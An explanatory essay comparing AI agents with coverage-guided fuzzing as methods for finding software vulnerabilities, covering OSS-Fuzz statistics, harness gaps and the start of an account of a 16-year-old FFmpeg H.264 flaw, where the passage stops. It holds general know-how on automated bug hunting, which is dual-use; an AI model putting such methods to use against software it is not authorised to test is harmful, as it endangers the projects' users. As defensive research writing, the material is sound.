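# Judging AI Agent Vulnerability Discovery Against a Decade of Fuzzing

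## How fuzzers and AI agents look for bugs

A fuzzer is a program that tests software by running it on a very large number of generated inputs and watching for failures. Barton Miller and colleagues built the first one in the early 1990s to learn how reliable Unix programs were, and fuzzing has since become a standard part of software security. Since 2016, Google's free OSS-Fuzz service has run fuzzers continuously on widely used open-source projects.

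AI agents are a much newer way to look for the same faults. An agent combines a large language model, which is a program trained on text and code, with tools for reading files and running commands, and a loop that lets the model use those tools repeatedly. The prompts, tools and loop make up the agent's scaffold. By 2026, agents were reporting hundreds of bugs in software that fuzzers had been testing for years.

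*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-decoding library, that had been "missed by every fuzzer and human who has reviewed the code". Even if that is true, it is hard to know what the agent has shown. Perhaps it can find bugs that no realistic amount of fuzzing would reach. But perhaps the fuzzers never ran that code under the right conditions, or any new method would have found new bugs, or Anthropic spent more on the search than anyone had before. Telling these explanations apart starts with what each method does when it looks for a bug.

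### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer produces bytes, but most software does not accept bare bytes. Someone therefore writes a fuzz harness, often called a fuzz target, which is a small function that passes an array of bytes to one part of the software. LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the manual for a widely used fuzzer, says a harness should be fast, behave the same way each time, tolerate any input and cover a narrow piece of code. The fuzzer cannot test code that the harness does not reach.

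The fuzzer starts from a seed corpus, which is a set of example inputs, such as a few small PNG, JPG and GIF files for a graphics library. It picks one input and mutates it by flipping bits, adding a small number to a byte, substituting a boundary value, or deleting and inserting blocks. Then it runs the harness on the result.

A coverage-guided fuzzer uses the code each input exercised to decide which inputs to keep. When developers compile the software for fuzzing, the compiler inserts a few instructions at each branch to record this coverage. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017) describes how this works in AFL, the fuzzer that made the technique popular after 2013. AFL keeps a 64-kilobyte table of jumps from one block of code to the next, with a rough count for each. If a mutated input takes a new jump, or takes an old one a markedly different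 number of times, AFL adds the input to the corpus and later mutates it. It discards the rest. AFL groups the counts into bands that double in size, so going from one to two counts as a change, but going from 101 to 102 does not. It often generates 80,000 inputs from a single seed in about a minute.

A small program shows why the feedback matters so much. This one, cut down from an example in LLVM's manual, fails only if the input begins with the letters H and I:

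```c
if (data[0] == 'H')
    if (data[1] == 'I')
        crash();
```

A blind fuzzer that draws two random bytes has a 1 in 65,536 (256 × 256) chance of triggering the failure on each try. It doesn't use near misses to guide later tries, so it needs 65,536 tries on average.

Now let a coverage-guided fuzzer start from the seed "AA" and use the crudest possible mutation, which overwrites one randomly chosen byte with a random value. The chance that it picks the first byte and writes an H there is 1/2 × 1/256, or 1 in 512. After about 512 tries, then, it produces "HA". That input still does not crash anything, but it enters the first `if`, which no earlier input had done, and the fuzzer keeps it. From "HA" the chance of getting the I is again 1 in 512. The whole search takes about 1,024 tries, a sixty-fourth of the blind fuzzer's average. (That assumes the fuzzer drops "AA" once it has something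 better. If it splits its time evenly between the two, the total is about 1,536.)

The gap widens quickly with the number of nested comparisons, *n*. The blind search needs 256ⁿ tries on average, and the guided one about 256*n*². For four bytes, that is 4.3 billion tries compared with 4,096. The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing*, a textbook chapter with runnable code, has both kinds of fuzzer search for the word "bad!" from the seed "good". After 30,000 inputs, the blind fuzzer had matched only the first letter, and the guided one had matched the first three.

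The example is easy for fuzzers, though, because the program checks one byte at a time. In SWEN90006's *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, a chapter of university course notes, the program checks the same four letters in a single four-byte comparison. Every wrong guess then follows the same path through the code, so the guided fuzzer gets no useful feedback and does no better than the blind one. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on finding backdoors by fuzzing, explains that newer fuzzers can get around this by splitting a long comparison into single-byte ones, or by working out which input bytes feed the comparison and filling them in. libFuzzer tracks comparison instructions by default, and its users can supply a dictionary of likely keywords. Even so, coverage guides the search only where getting closer to the bug means running new code.

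Google's *Coverage guided vs blackbox fuzzing* still recommends blind fuzzing for large or slow programs and for highly structured inputs such as JavaScript, where the fuzzer can generate valid files from scratch.

To detect bugs, the loop also needs an oracle, which decides whether a run has gone wrong. A crash is the simplest oracle but a poor one, since a program can write past the end of a block of memory and keep running. Developers therefore compile the software with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program as soon as it makes certain kinds of error. AddressSanitizer catches accesses outside a memory block or to memory that the program has already released. MemorySanitizer catches reads of uninitialized memory, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer catches errors such as integer overflow. The fuzzer misses other errors, such as wrong answers, unless someone builds an oracle for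 them.

When a sanitizer fires, the fuzzer saves the input that triggered it. A busy campaign saves many inputs for the same bug, so the next step is to remove duplicates. ClusterFuzz, the system Google uses to run fuzzers at scale, derives a signature from the stack trace, the list of functions that were active when the program failed. Google's *Glossary* calls this signature the crash state, and ClusterFuzz treats crashes that share it as one bug. AFL uses a looser rule and counts a crash as unique if the input also covered something new, so one bug can yield many "unique" crashes.

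Signatures can also miss duplicates. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) traces a report that ClusterFuzz filed on 11 May 2026 against V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. ClusterFuzz closed the report the same day, before any developer had touched it. The report was most likely a duplicate of another bug, with a slightly different stack trace, and the fix for that bug resolved both. Raw report counts therefore depend partly on how well duplicates are removed.

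Last, the fuzzer shrinks the saved input as far as it can while still triggering the same bug. The developer then receives a short file that reproduces the failure.

### An agent's run

Carlini and colleagues describe a simple scaffold. They put the software and its source code in a container with no internet connection and give a coding agent what is essentially a request to find a vulnerability. Because identical agents might all find the same bug, each agent gets a different file to focus on. The model first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to hold an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that parses raw data from the internet gets a 5. The agents start with the highest-rated files.

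From there a run resembles a human code audit. The agent reads the file and the code around it, forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong, writes an input to trigger it, and runs the software. If nothing happens, it may add debugging output, revise the hypothesis and try again. The run ends when the agent either states that it found no bug or submits a report with a proof-of-concept input that triggers the bug. AddressSanitizer confirms the memory error. A second agent then receives the report and a prompt asking whether the bug is "real and interesting". It mainly filters out faults that are technically valid but would affect almost nobody, because a sanitizer cannot judge how many people a fault would affect. Human experts check the most severe reports before anyone contacts the developers.

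An agent's search for a bug can be untidy, probably much like a human auditor's. In October 2024 an agent called Big Sleep found a memory error in SQLite, a database engine, and Project Zero (2024), the Google security team that built the agent with Google DeepMind, published parts of the run. The agent started from a recent change to the SQLite code and was told to look for related problems that the change had not fixed. It proposed that SQLite mishandled certain query conditions, and adapted a test from the change. The test failed because it depended on an extension missing from that build, so the agent searched the source for a built-in feature that would exercise the same code. It wrote a query around that feature and hit an assertion, a check that the developers had written into the debug version. The bug was slightly different from the one the agent had set out to find. The agent's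 early explanations were vague and became precise only after the crash.

Fuzzers and AI agents use different information to search for bugs. A coverage-guided fuzzer gets one narrow fact per run, whether the input exercised something new, and makes up for it with millions of runs. An agent makes far fewer attempts but can plan each one using the source code, error messages and debugger output, so it can work toward a specific condition even when the steps along the way produce no new coverage. An agent can also describe a convincing bug that does not exist, whereas a fuzzer's report always comes with an input that made the program fail.

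The sanitizer therefore matters as much to the agent as to the fuzzer. Carlini and colleagues concentrate on memory errors partly because AddressSanitizer separates real ones from invented ones. This keeps their reports trustworthy, but it also means they mostly count bugs for which fuzzers already have a good oracle, and leave out many that an agent might notice but a sanitizer would miss.

### Hybrids

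Few systems in use today are purely fuzzers or purely AI agents. Google says its Chrome team used language models in 2023 to extend the reach of its fuzzers, then in 2025 and 2026 moved on to agents that look for bugs directly.

One common way to combine the two is to have a model write the harness and a fuzzer do the search. Google (2024) did this across OSS-Fuzz, and one of the new harnesses led to a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. The discovery depended on both the model and the fuzzer. A fuzzer generated the input that exposed the flaw, but as far as Google could tell, no fuzzer could have found it through the harnesses that people had written. CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) describes a more ambitious system, under construction at a Polish cybersecurity centre, in which a model prepares the whole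 campaign and sorts the results.

Other systems run a fuzzer and AI agents side by side. Gondar, a bug-finding system for Java software, passes its agents' inputs to a fuzzer called Jazzer for further mutation. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes inputs passing from the fuzzer to the agents as well. When the fuzzer reaches a dangerous piece of code, an agent starts from the input that reached it. The agent's failed attempts go back to the fuzzer, since mutating one that came close may trigger the bug.

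*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in combining agents with fuzzing. One agent marks suspicious points in the code, and a second checks whether an input could reach them. A third writes short Python programs that generate candidate inputs, and a fuzzer assigned to the suspicious point runs each candidate under a sanitizer. While the model prepares its next attempt, this fuzzer mutates the candidates that failed. Another fuzzer explores the whole program in the background, starting from seeds that a model wrote. Sheng and colleagues record which fuzzer produced each find, but this cannot settle whether the agent or the fuzzer deserves the credit, because the first fuzzer both runs the agent's inputs and mutates them.

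Agents that start from past bugs resemble fuzzers more in how they organize the search than in the tools they use. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes AFuzz, a system whose seeds are old bug reports, some of them from fuzzing campaigns, instead of input files. For each report, the agents work out the root cause, suggest other places in the code where the same mistake could occur, and test each suggestion by writing and running code. To avoid repeating work, AFuzz keeps a list of the places and hypotheses it has already examined, which is close to what a coverage table does for a fuzzer.

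Comparisons of "AI versus fuzzing" therefore often compare mixtures of techniques. The cleaner ones name two particular systems. Groß, for example, compares Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs, on a single target, V8. Both systems examine newly added V8 code and report through ClusterFuzz. This comparison is still narrower than its title suggests, because Fuzzilli is a specialised tool for JavaScript engines and incorporates years of human knowledge about them. An off-the-shelf fuzzer would be a weaker baseline.

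### What counts as a find

Reports on both methods also mix up four words. A bug is any fault that makes a program behave in a way its developers did not intend. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm. A CVE is a numbered entry for one disclosed vulnerability in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to achieve something an attacker wants.

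Researchers adapt these terms to what they can measure. Sheng and colleagues call a code location vulnerable if some input makes a sanitizer report a crash there on every run. This rule is easy to check, but it counts harmless crashes and misses serious flaws that trigger no sanitizer. Groß uses the developers' response, calling a report actionable if it is neither a duplicate nor intended behaviour and at least one fix refers to it. Park and Yun give separate figures for bugs, vulnerabilities that earned a reward, and CVEs. A headline that quotes only the bug count sounds much more impressive than one that quotes the CVE count.

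The FFmpeg report doesn't establish how much fuzzing the code had received, what that fuzzing had already found, or why it missed this bug. Fuzzing researchers have argued for years over how to rank fuzzers, and their rules apply just as well to comparing a fuzzer with an agent. The two methods can be compared on live software or on programs whose bugs are known in advance, but only the latter lets researchers count the bugs each method missed. The methods may also find different kinds of bugs, in which case the total number found would leave out the most useful information. Both find new bugs more slowly as a search goes on, so the cost per bug depends heavily on when it is measured.

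## What OSS-Fuzz has found since 2016

By September 2024 OSS-Fuzz had already reported more than 400 bugs in FFmpeg, the library in Anthropic's example, compared with an average of 22 per project, according to *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (2024). Google started the service in response to Heartbleed, a memory error in OpenSSL that fuzzing could have caught, according to Vumetric's *Google urges open source community to fuzz test code* (2022). The service's record is probably the best evidence of what routine fuzzing finds, but it needs careful reading because Google has changed what it counts.

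### From enrolment to disclosure

Google accepts established open-source projects into OSS-Fuzz. It mainly considers how exposed the software is to remote attack and how many users and other projects depend on it, according to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A maintainer or an outside volunteer writes the fuzz harnesses and the project supplies build instructions, as Google's *Architecture* describes, and Google handles the remaining steps.

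By default, Google rebuilds each project once a day, so the fuzzers work on recent code. ClusterFuzz runs the harnesses under sanitizers with libFuzzer, Honggfuzz and AFL++, a maintained successor to AFL. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) describes how ClusterFuzz narrows down when a new bug was introduced. It takes one version of the software that handles the input correctly and a later one that crashes, tests the version halfway between, and keeps halving the gap until it has a short run of commits (individual code changes), one of which probably introduced the bug.

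ClusterFuzz then files a report in a restricted tracker and notifies the project's owners. After they change the code, it runs the input again and closes the report if the failure no longer occurs. The report becomes public when it is closed or 90 days after filing, whichever comes first. Google's *Bug Disclosure Guidelines* allow up to 14 more days if the developers have already scheduled a release with the fix.

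Google reports any input that takes more than about 25 seconds or 2.5 gigabytes of memory as a bug because such inputs slow the fuzzer down, though the developers may not agree that anything is wrong. It has no good way to remove duplicates among these reports, so it files only one timeout and one out-of-memory report per harness at a time, and files the next of each kind only after the developers fix the last. The counts for these two kinds of bug therefore depend partly on how fast developers fix them.

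Since July 2026 Google has also attached AI-written patches to some reports. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agent CodeMender looks for the cause of a memory error in C or C++ code and proposes a fix, which Google engineers review during the trial phase. If this works well, more bugs will be fixed even if the fuzzers find no more than before.

### The published totals

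Google's progress report *OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017) gave the first total, after five months. The latest is on Google's front page for the project on the code-sharing site GitHub, also titled *OSS-Fuzz*. In the table below, the 2018 figure comes from Google's *A New Chapter for OSS-Fuzz* (2018) and the February 2023 figure from Google's *Taking the next step* (2023). Vumetric relayed the September 2022 figures, and the other two rows come from older versions of the front page.

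| Date | Projects | Vulnerabilities | Bugs | What Google counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 47 | 264 (potential) | over 1,000 | found |
| November 2018 | not given | not given | over 9,000 | reported |
| July 2022 | 650 | not given | over 40,500 | found |
| September 2022 | not given | over 8,000 | 26,000 | fixed |
| February 2023 | 850 | over 8,800 | 28,000 | fixed |
| August 2023 | 1,000 | over 10,000 | 36,000 | identified and fixed |
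| May 2025 | 1,000 | over 13,000 | 50,000 | identified and fixed |

Google has not published a total newer than its May 2025 figures. In September 2026 its front page still showed those figures, and Kilian and Ingram wrote only of "tens of thousands of bugs".

The bug total appears to fall between July 2022 and August 2023 because Google switched from counting bugs found to counting bugs fixed. Developers had fixed only 56,173 (77%) of the 72,660 reports that Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) collected from the tracker around the start of 2025 for *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*.

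It is also unclear whether the 50,000 bugs include the 13,000 vulnerabilities. In 2017 the vulnerabilities were a subset of the bugs, but in September 2022 Vumetric listed 8,000 vulnerabilities and 26,000 "other bugs" separately. The tracker doesn't settle the question for 2025. If the 50,000 includes the vulnerabilities, it is lower than the number of fixes Shirai and colleagues had counted some months earlier. If the two figures are separate, they total 63,000, and developers must have fixed almost 7,000 bugs in about four months, far above the usual rate. So the number of fixed bugs is somewhere between 50,000 and the low 60,000s.

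### How many a month

In the 21 months from August 2023 to May 2025, OSS-Fuzz's vulnerability total rose by 3,000 and its bug total by 14,000, or about 143 vulnerabilities and 667 bugs a month.

Rounding makes the vulnerability estimate imprecise. If Google rounds each total down to the nearest thousand, the true rise could be between about 2,000 and 4,000, or 95 to 190 a month. The same assumption puts the bug estimate between about 620 and 715 a month. Changes in counting may matter more. The table's totals work out to 400 bugs a month from September 2022 to February 2023, more than 1,300 a month until August 2023, and 667 a month after that. Such a large, temporary rise probably doesn't reflect a change in how buggy the software was. The vulnerability figures for the same periods are steadier, at 160, 200 and 143 a month.

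The service also grew. Google's OSS-Fuzz front page gave the number of projects as 1,000 in both 2023 and 2025, but Shirai and colleagues counted 1,288 in January 2025. In their data from 878 projects with at least a year of measurements, detection rates were highest early on, because many bugs were already in the code when continuous fuzzing began. Some of the bugs found each month are therefore a one-time backlog from newly enrolled projects.

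OSS-Fuzz found bugs much faster per project in its first months, when it was working through a backlog. By May 2017, it had found 264 potential vulnerabilities in 47 projects in five months, slightly more than one per project per month. The recent rate, 143 a month across 1,000 to 1,300 projects, is one per project every seven to nine months, or about a tenth as high. The comparison is rough, since the early figure includes unfixed bugs and the first 47 projects were hardly a random sample. When a company first runs an AI agent over OSS-Fuzz projects, as Anthropic has, it also finds a backlog of bugs. Comparing its results with OSS-Fuzz's current monthly rate would flatter the agent, so the early months of fuzzing are a fairer comparison.

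### What the reports contain

Ding and Le Goues published the first study of the OSS-Fuzz tracker, *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, in 2021. They examined 23,907 reports on 316 projects, filed between May 2016 and October 2020, and grouped the most common faults by the harm they could do.

About 52% of the 23,907 bugs mainly threatened availability. They made the program crash, hang or run out of memory, but did not directly let anyone read or change data. Another 23% were signs of faulty logic, such as integer overflows and failed assertions, which may or may not affect security. About 14% were dangerous memory reads, which can leak secrets as Heartbleed did. Only 2%, or 438 reports, were writes past the end of a buffer, which can let an attacker run code and are the kind of bug people tend to picture when they read about vulnerabilities.

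Some reports are also hard to act on. Ding and Le Goues classed 13% as flaky because the saved input did not reliably reproduce the failure. Timeouts were flaky 30% of the time, perhaps because they depend on how busy the machine is. Developers left 86% of the flaky bugs unfixed, compared with 12% of the others. At the time of the study, 22% of all bugs had no verified fix, and those had been unfixed for a median of 437 days. Developers do not think every real failure is worth fixing, so reports can go unfixed even with the "near-zero false positive rate" that Kilian and Ingram credit to OSS-Fuzz.

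For the rest, the median time from a bug's introduction to its detection was 5 days, and from detection to a verified fix 5.3 days. Developers met the 90-day deadline for 90% of the bugs they fixed. They were slower with fuzz blockers, which occur so often that they keep the fuzzer from testing the code behind them. Blockers took a median of 12 days to fix, compared with 4 for similar bugs that weren't blockers.

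A 2023 study by Keller and colleagues, as reported by Kato and colleagues, found a much longer delay, with a median of 324 days from introduction to fix and only about 2 of those days after detection. The two results probably differ because the studies dated the introduction of bugs differently. Ding and Le Goues used ClusterFuzz's estimate, which requires an earlier version that did not crash and so cannot date a bug present in every version ClusterFuzz could test. Keller and colleagues traced bugs through the projects' commits, which can go back further. If this explanation is right, the 5-day figure measures how quickly OSS-Fuzz catches new bugs and is weak evidence of how long older ones had been there.

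Recent code changes introduced 77% of the roughly 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs in an analysis by Zhu and Böhme, which Kato and colleagues cite. In Kato and colleagues' own data on 15 C and C++ projects, developers introduced a vulnerability on 2.3% of days, or about eight days a year per project, counting only vulnerabilities that someone later found. Many of the bugs OSS-Fuzz reports each month did not exist a year earlier. An agent that audits code untouched since 2010 is doing a different job, so neither method's total is much evidence of how well it would have done the other's job.

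Ding and Le Goues could link only 98 of the 23,907 reports (0.4%) to a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Of those 98, 80 were dangerous memory reads or writes. The true number of CVEs may be higher, because the researchers could match only entries that cite the OSS-Fuzz report. Still, they concluded that open-source developers rarely file CVEs for what the fuzzers find, perhaps because the developers don't know the process or don't want the work. CVE counts are a poor way to compare OSS-Fuzz with an AI company, because a company that wants credit for its agent has much more reason to request a CVE for each vulnerability than a volunteer who has just fixed an automated report.

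The public database OSV automatically imports security bugs from OSS-Fuzz, but it is also far from complete. In August 2026, OSV's *A distributed vulnerability database for Open Source* listed 3,982 entries for OSS-Fuzz, less than a third of the 13,000 vulnerabilities reported on Google's OSS-Fuzz front page. Researchers who treat OSV as a full list of what fuzzing has found will credit agents with some bugs that fuzzers found first.

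Discovery also comes in bursts. In most projects with more than 200 bugs, Ding and Le Goues saw long quiet periods interrupted by sudden runs of reports. ClusterFuzz contributes to this by giving more machines to harnesses that are reaching new code. An average of 143 vulnerabilities a month therefore can't be used to estimate how many to expect from a single project or in a single month.

### Differences between languages

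In *Does Programming Language Matter?*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2026) returned to the tracker with a larger sample of 61,444 bugs and 999,248 builds from 559 projects, grouped by main programming language. They included only reports that developers had resolved and projects with at least ten bugs, so their detection rates are probably too high for OSS-Fuzz as a whole.

The median project produced about 0.02 bugs per build, or roughly one every seven weeks if it builds once a day. ClusterFuzz had labelled 23% of all the bugs as vulnerabilities, close to the 26% that Chang and colleagues reported in 2017. The languages differ a good deal in other respects:

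| Language | Bugs in the study | Reproducible reports (median project) | Days to detection (median project) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5,364 | about 85% | 7.0 |
| C++ | 47,128 | about 90% | 9.5 |
| Go | 3,180 | about 50% | not measured |
| Java | 2,339 | about 85% | 2.8 |
| Python | 769 | about 85% | 26.8 |
| Rust | 2,664 | about 99% | 3.9 |

C++ accounts for 77% of the bugs, so an average over the whole service mostly reflects C++. Around half of the C and C++ bugs were failures to manage memory or other resources, a category that includes buffer overflows, timeouts and running out of memory. In Python, 79% were control-flow failures such as failed assertions and runaway recursion. Shirai and colleagues caution that this may not reflect the true mix of bugs in Python programs. Fuzzers may just be bad at detecting other kinds there.

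The vulnerability labels should be read with similar caution. ClusterFuzz had marked 46% of the Java bugs as vulnerabilities, the highest share of any language, but nearly all of them were at the third of its four severity levels. It had marked fewer than 10% of the Rust bugs as vulnerabilities, and most of those were in the top two levels. Shirai and colleagues attribute the Java result to Java's built-in memory protection. The labelling may also explain some of it, since software assigns the severity when it files the report and no person judges what an attacker could do.

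Their most useful finding for judging agents concerns patch coverage, the share of newly changed code that the fuzzers execute. The median was about 30% for Go and 23% for Python, but below 10% for C, C++, Java and Rust. Yet Java and Rust had the shortest detection times. Both can be true because detection time is measured only for bugs that a fuzzer eventually found. Fuzzers may catch a mistake within days when it lies on a path they already test, while most new code is not fuzzed.

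### The computing behind the totals

Google has not published how much computing OSS-Fuzz uses, either in processor time or in money. The available fragments disagree wildly.

Chang and colleagues wrote in 2017 that OSS-Fuzz was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day. At the 80,000 inputs a minute that AFL can process, that would take about 87,000 processor cores, though simple libFuzzer harnesses can run much faster and would need fewer. On the 2022 ClusterFuzz front page, Google describes the software's capacity and gives the size of the OSS-Fuzz installation as 100,000 virtual machines. Each fuzzing machine has one core, so if all of them ran continuously, each vulnerability would take about 58 core-years to find at the recent rate of 143 a month.

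A 2025 paper by Shirai and colleagues instead describes continuous fuzzing as running for about ten minutes a day by default. At that rate, 1,288 projects would keep only nine machines busy, and finding a vulnerability would take about 46 core-hours. The ten-minute figure is probably the default for CIFuzz, a companion tool that tests individual code changes, rather than the total for ClusterFuzz. The higher estimate is more plausible, but it assumes that the machines were always busy and that there were as many in 2025 as in 2022.

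## Why bugs survive years of fuzzing

AI companies often describe a bug an agent found as having survived years of fuzzing. In many cases the fuzzers had no chance to find the bug, although the phrase suggests they had many chances and missed it every time.

A fuzzer reports a bug only if, in the same run, the input reaches the faulty code, the program is in a state where the fault matters, and an oracle detects the failure. If *p* is the chance that all three happen in a given run, the chance that the bug survives *N* runs is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−*pN*) when *p* is small.

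If a bug has a *p* of one in a billion and a fuzzer runs 80,000 inputs a minute, a speed AFL can reach, one processor working all year runs 42 billion inputs and is practically certain to find the bug. At ten minutes a day, it runs only 292 million, and the bug has about a three in four chance of surviving the year. These estimates treat *p* as fixed, though a coverage-guided fuzzer's odds change as its corpus grows. Google has not published how much computing each OSS-Fuzz project receives, so the number of years a project has been fuzzed is a poor guide to how much testing its code has had.

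When *p* is zero, more runs don't help. Code that no harness reaches has a *p* of zero, as does a failure that no oracle checks for. A faulty harness can also make *p* zero. A long campaign is evidence that a bug is hard to find only if the fuzzers ran the code properly and rarely put it in the failing state.

### Code that no harness reaches

GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes three projects that had been in OSS-Fuzz for years when outside researchers found serious vulnerabilities in them. Its author audits open-source software for GitHub Security Lab.

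The clearest case is GStreamer, which plays media files on the GNOME desktop for Linux. In December 2024, GitHub reported 29 new vulnerabilities in it, after seven years of continuous fuzzing. GStreamer had only two active harnesses, which covered about 19% of its code. By comparison, OpenSSL has 139 harnesses, and the compression library bzip2 has 93% coverage, though bzip2 is a much smaller program, so high coverage is easier to reach. GitHub does not say how many of the 29 were in the uncovered code, but the low coverage probably explains most of them.

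Poppler, which displays PDF files, looks better, with 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage. But Evince, a document viewer that uses Poppler, also ships with DjVuLibre, a library for an older document format. The OSS-Fuzz build did not include DjVuLibre, and the author found a critical vulnerability there. Coverage percentages count only code in the build, so Poppler's 60% did not reflect this gap. Other libraries that Poppler depends on were in the build but apparently lacked coverage instrumentation, so the fuzzer got no feedback from them.

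Fuzzing left a gap in Exiv2, a library for image metadata, because people who write harnesses tend to concentrate on code that reads files, where a malicious file is the obvious threat, and neglect code that writes them. Fuzzing found several vulnerabilities after Exiv2 joined OSS-Fuzz in 2021, but researchers were still reporting others in 2025. Code that writes files matters more than it seems to, because services that convert images or make thumbnails run it automatically.

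GitHub adds that some enrolled projects fail to build, so OSS-Fuzz does not test them, though their developers may assume Google is protecting them.

These cases were chosen because bugs had survived in them, so they can't show how common the problem is. Better evidence comes from changing the harnesses while keeping the fuzzing technique the same. Google did this with language models, which drafted harnesses, fixed compilation errors, ran the harnesses and corrected obvious mistakes. By late 2024, the new harnesses had extended coverage in 272 C and C++ projects by more than 370,000 lines, or about 1,400 per project. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434.

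The harnesses led to 26 new vulnerabilities, about one for every 14,000 newly covered lines, in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One was CVE-2024-9143, the old OpenSSL flaw described earlier. GitHub cites OpenSSL as its example of a heavily fuzzed project, so even a project with many harnesses can have old code that they don't test.

Google's result isn't quite a controlled experiment, because Google did not report what the old harnesses would have found with the same extra computing. At least one of the 26 bugs also did not depend on reaching a new function. It was in cJSON, a small JSON library, in a function that already had a human-written harness. The AI-written harness for that function found the bug after the old one had missed it. Google attributes this to different flags and configurations, which can make the same lines of code behave differently.

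FuzzingBrain, the Texas A&M University group behind the hybrid system described earlier, had a similar experience in 2026 when it turned to projects without good fuzz coverage. In two weeks it generated 472 harnesses for 58 libraries used by Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, and reported 30 vulnerabilities. Maintainers had acknowledged 16 of them when the team published its results.

New code is especially likely to go untested, since fuzzers execute less than a tenth of the changed lines in the typical C or C++ project. An agent that reads source files one by one needs no harness to start, which may be its biggest practical advantage over OSS-Fuzz. But that advantage is only over the harnesses people have already written, and a model can also write more of them.

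### Harnesses with bugs of their own

A harness can contain mistakes even when the dashboard shows it running every day. For example, if a library requires an object to be initialised before its parameters are set, a harness that does these in the wrong order may get an error immediately. The fuzzer then feeds inputs for years to a function that rejects every one of them for the same reason. A harness may also overwrite some of the fuzzer's bytes before they reach the library, so that part of the input never varies.

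Faulty harnesses can also produce false crashes. For example, if the harness does not release memory, a sanitizer reports a leak that is not in the library. A false crash that occurs on most inputs is also a fuzz blocker.

FuzzingBrain checks harnesses against four criteria. A harness must be correctly coded, and it must call the library's functions in the order and with the arguments the library expects. It must respect the library's security boundary, meaning that any crash should be reproducible through the functions ordinary users call. Finally, it must start from a function that attackers could plausibly reach, not a leftover demonstration that no longer ships.

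The security boundary is the least obvious of the four. FuzzingBrain cites FlatBuffers, a data-storage library whose documentation tells users to run a verifier on untrusted data before reading it. A harness that skips the verifier will easily crash the library, but the maintainers do not accept such crashes as bugs.

*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) describes an audit of 586 OSS-Fuzz harnesses from 70 projects. The auditors checked only whether each harness's code was correct and whether it used the library correctly, reasoning that a library's own developers may knowingly cross its boundaries. They found 53 violations, or 9% of the harnesses, in 28 of the projects. They withdrew one other report after a maintainer pointed out that the library already handled the case.

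The team sent the developers a fix for each of the 53 faulty harnesses, and the developers had verified or merged 45 of the fixes by the time FuzzingBrain was published, which suggests that most of the faults were real. Fourteen of the harnesses had been producing false crashes.

The repairs uncovered only two bugs in the libraries themselves. One was a memory leak in tidy-html5, a tool that cleans up web pages. The other had been in OpenSSL for 25 years. Some old encryption code did not check one of its arguments, so it could read past the end of a block of memory. The team rated the bug low severity, and OpenSSL has fixed it.

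Faulty harnesses appear to be fairly common, but the audit gives little reason to think they hide a large share of the surviving bugs. The 53 repairs led to two bugs, a low yield compared with what new harnesses have found. This may be an underestimate, because the auditors set out to correct the harnesses and did not try to maximise coverage afterwards.

Machine-written harnesses need more checking. In two weeks on Chromium's libraries, FuzzingBrain reported 30 crashes and discarded 52, nearly two-thirds of the total, after its own review. Google presumably also sorted through many crashes to arrive at the 26 vulnerabilities found with its AI-written harnesses.

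### Code that ran without failing

Line coverage records whether a line ran, and a bug may need the line to run with one particular value. GitHub illustrates this with a small web server that divides one number by another, roughly as follows:

```c
size = content_length / (4312 - padding);
```

The sender of a request chooses `padding`. If it is exactly 4312, the program divides by zero and crashes. A fuzzer executed the function 1,910 times without hitting that value, and the coverage report marked the line with the division as tested. If `padding` is a 32-bit number and the fuzzer chose it at random, the chance of hitting 4312 in 1,910 tries was about 1 in 2 million.

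The program makes no comparison, so the usual techniques for getting past a difficult one don't help. libFuzzer can be set to track the values used in divisions, which would work here, but users can restrict this tracking only by file or function. One proposed remedy is to choose an important variable, divide its possible values into ranges, and give each range its own branch, so that reaching a new range counts as new coverage. But someone has to guess which variables are important, because tracking all of them would overwhelm the fuzzer.

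Running the same code in a different order can also leave a program in a very different state, for example when it passes data through a series of plugins that change shared variables. Ordinary coverage may look the same either way. Some fuzzers can record each jump together with the steps before it, but the number of combinations grows fast. GitHub's author aims for over 90% ordinary coverage and considers 60% very good for coverage that includes those steps.

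#### The FFmpeg bug

The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw that Anthropic's model found is a clear example of a bug that depends on a state fuzzing almost never produces. It is in the code for H.264, a common video format. Each frame consists of one or more slices, and each slice is a run of small square blocks of the picture. After decoding the blocks, FFmpeg smooths the edges between neighbours, and to do this it often needs to know whether two neighbouring blocks belong to the same slice.

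FFmpeg keeps a table that records each block's slice number. Each entry has 16 bits, so it can hold numbers up to 65,535. FFmpeg first fills the table with 65,535 as a marker that no slice owns the position. Positions just outside the picture keep this marker permanently.

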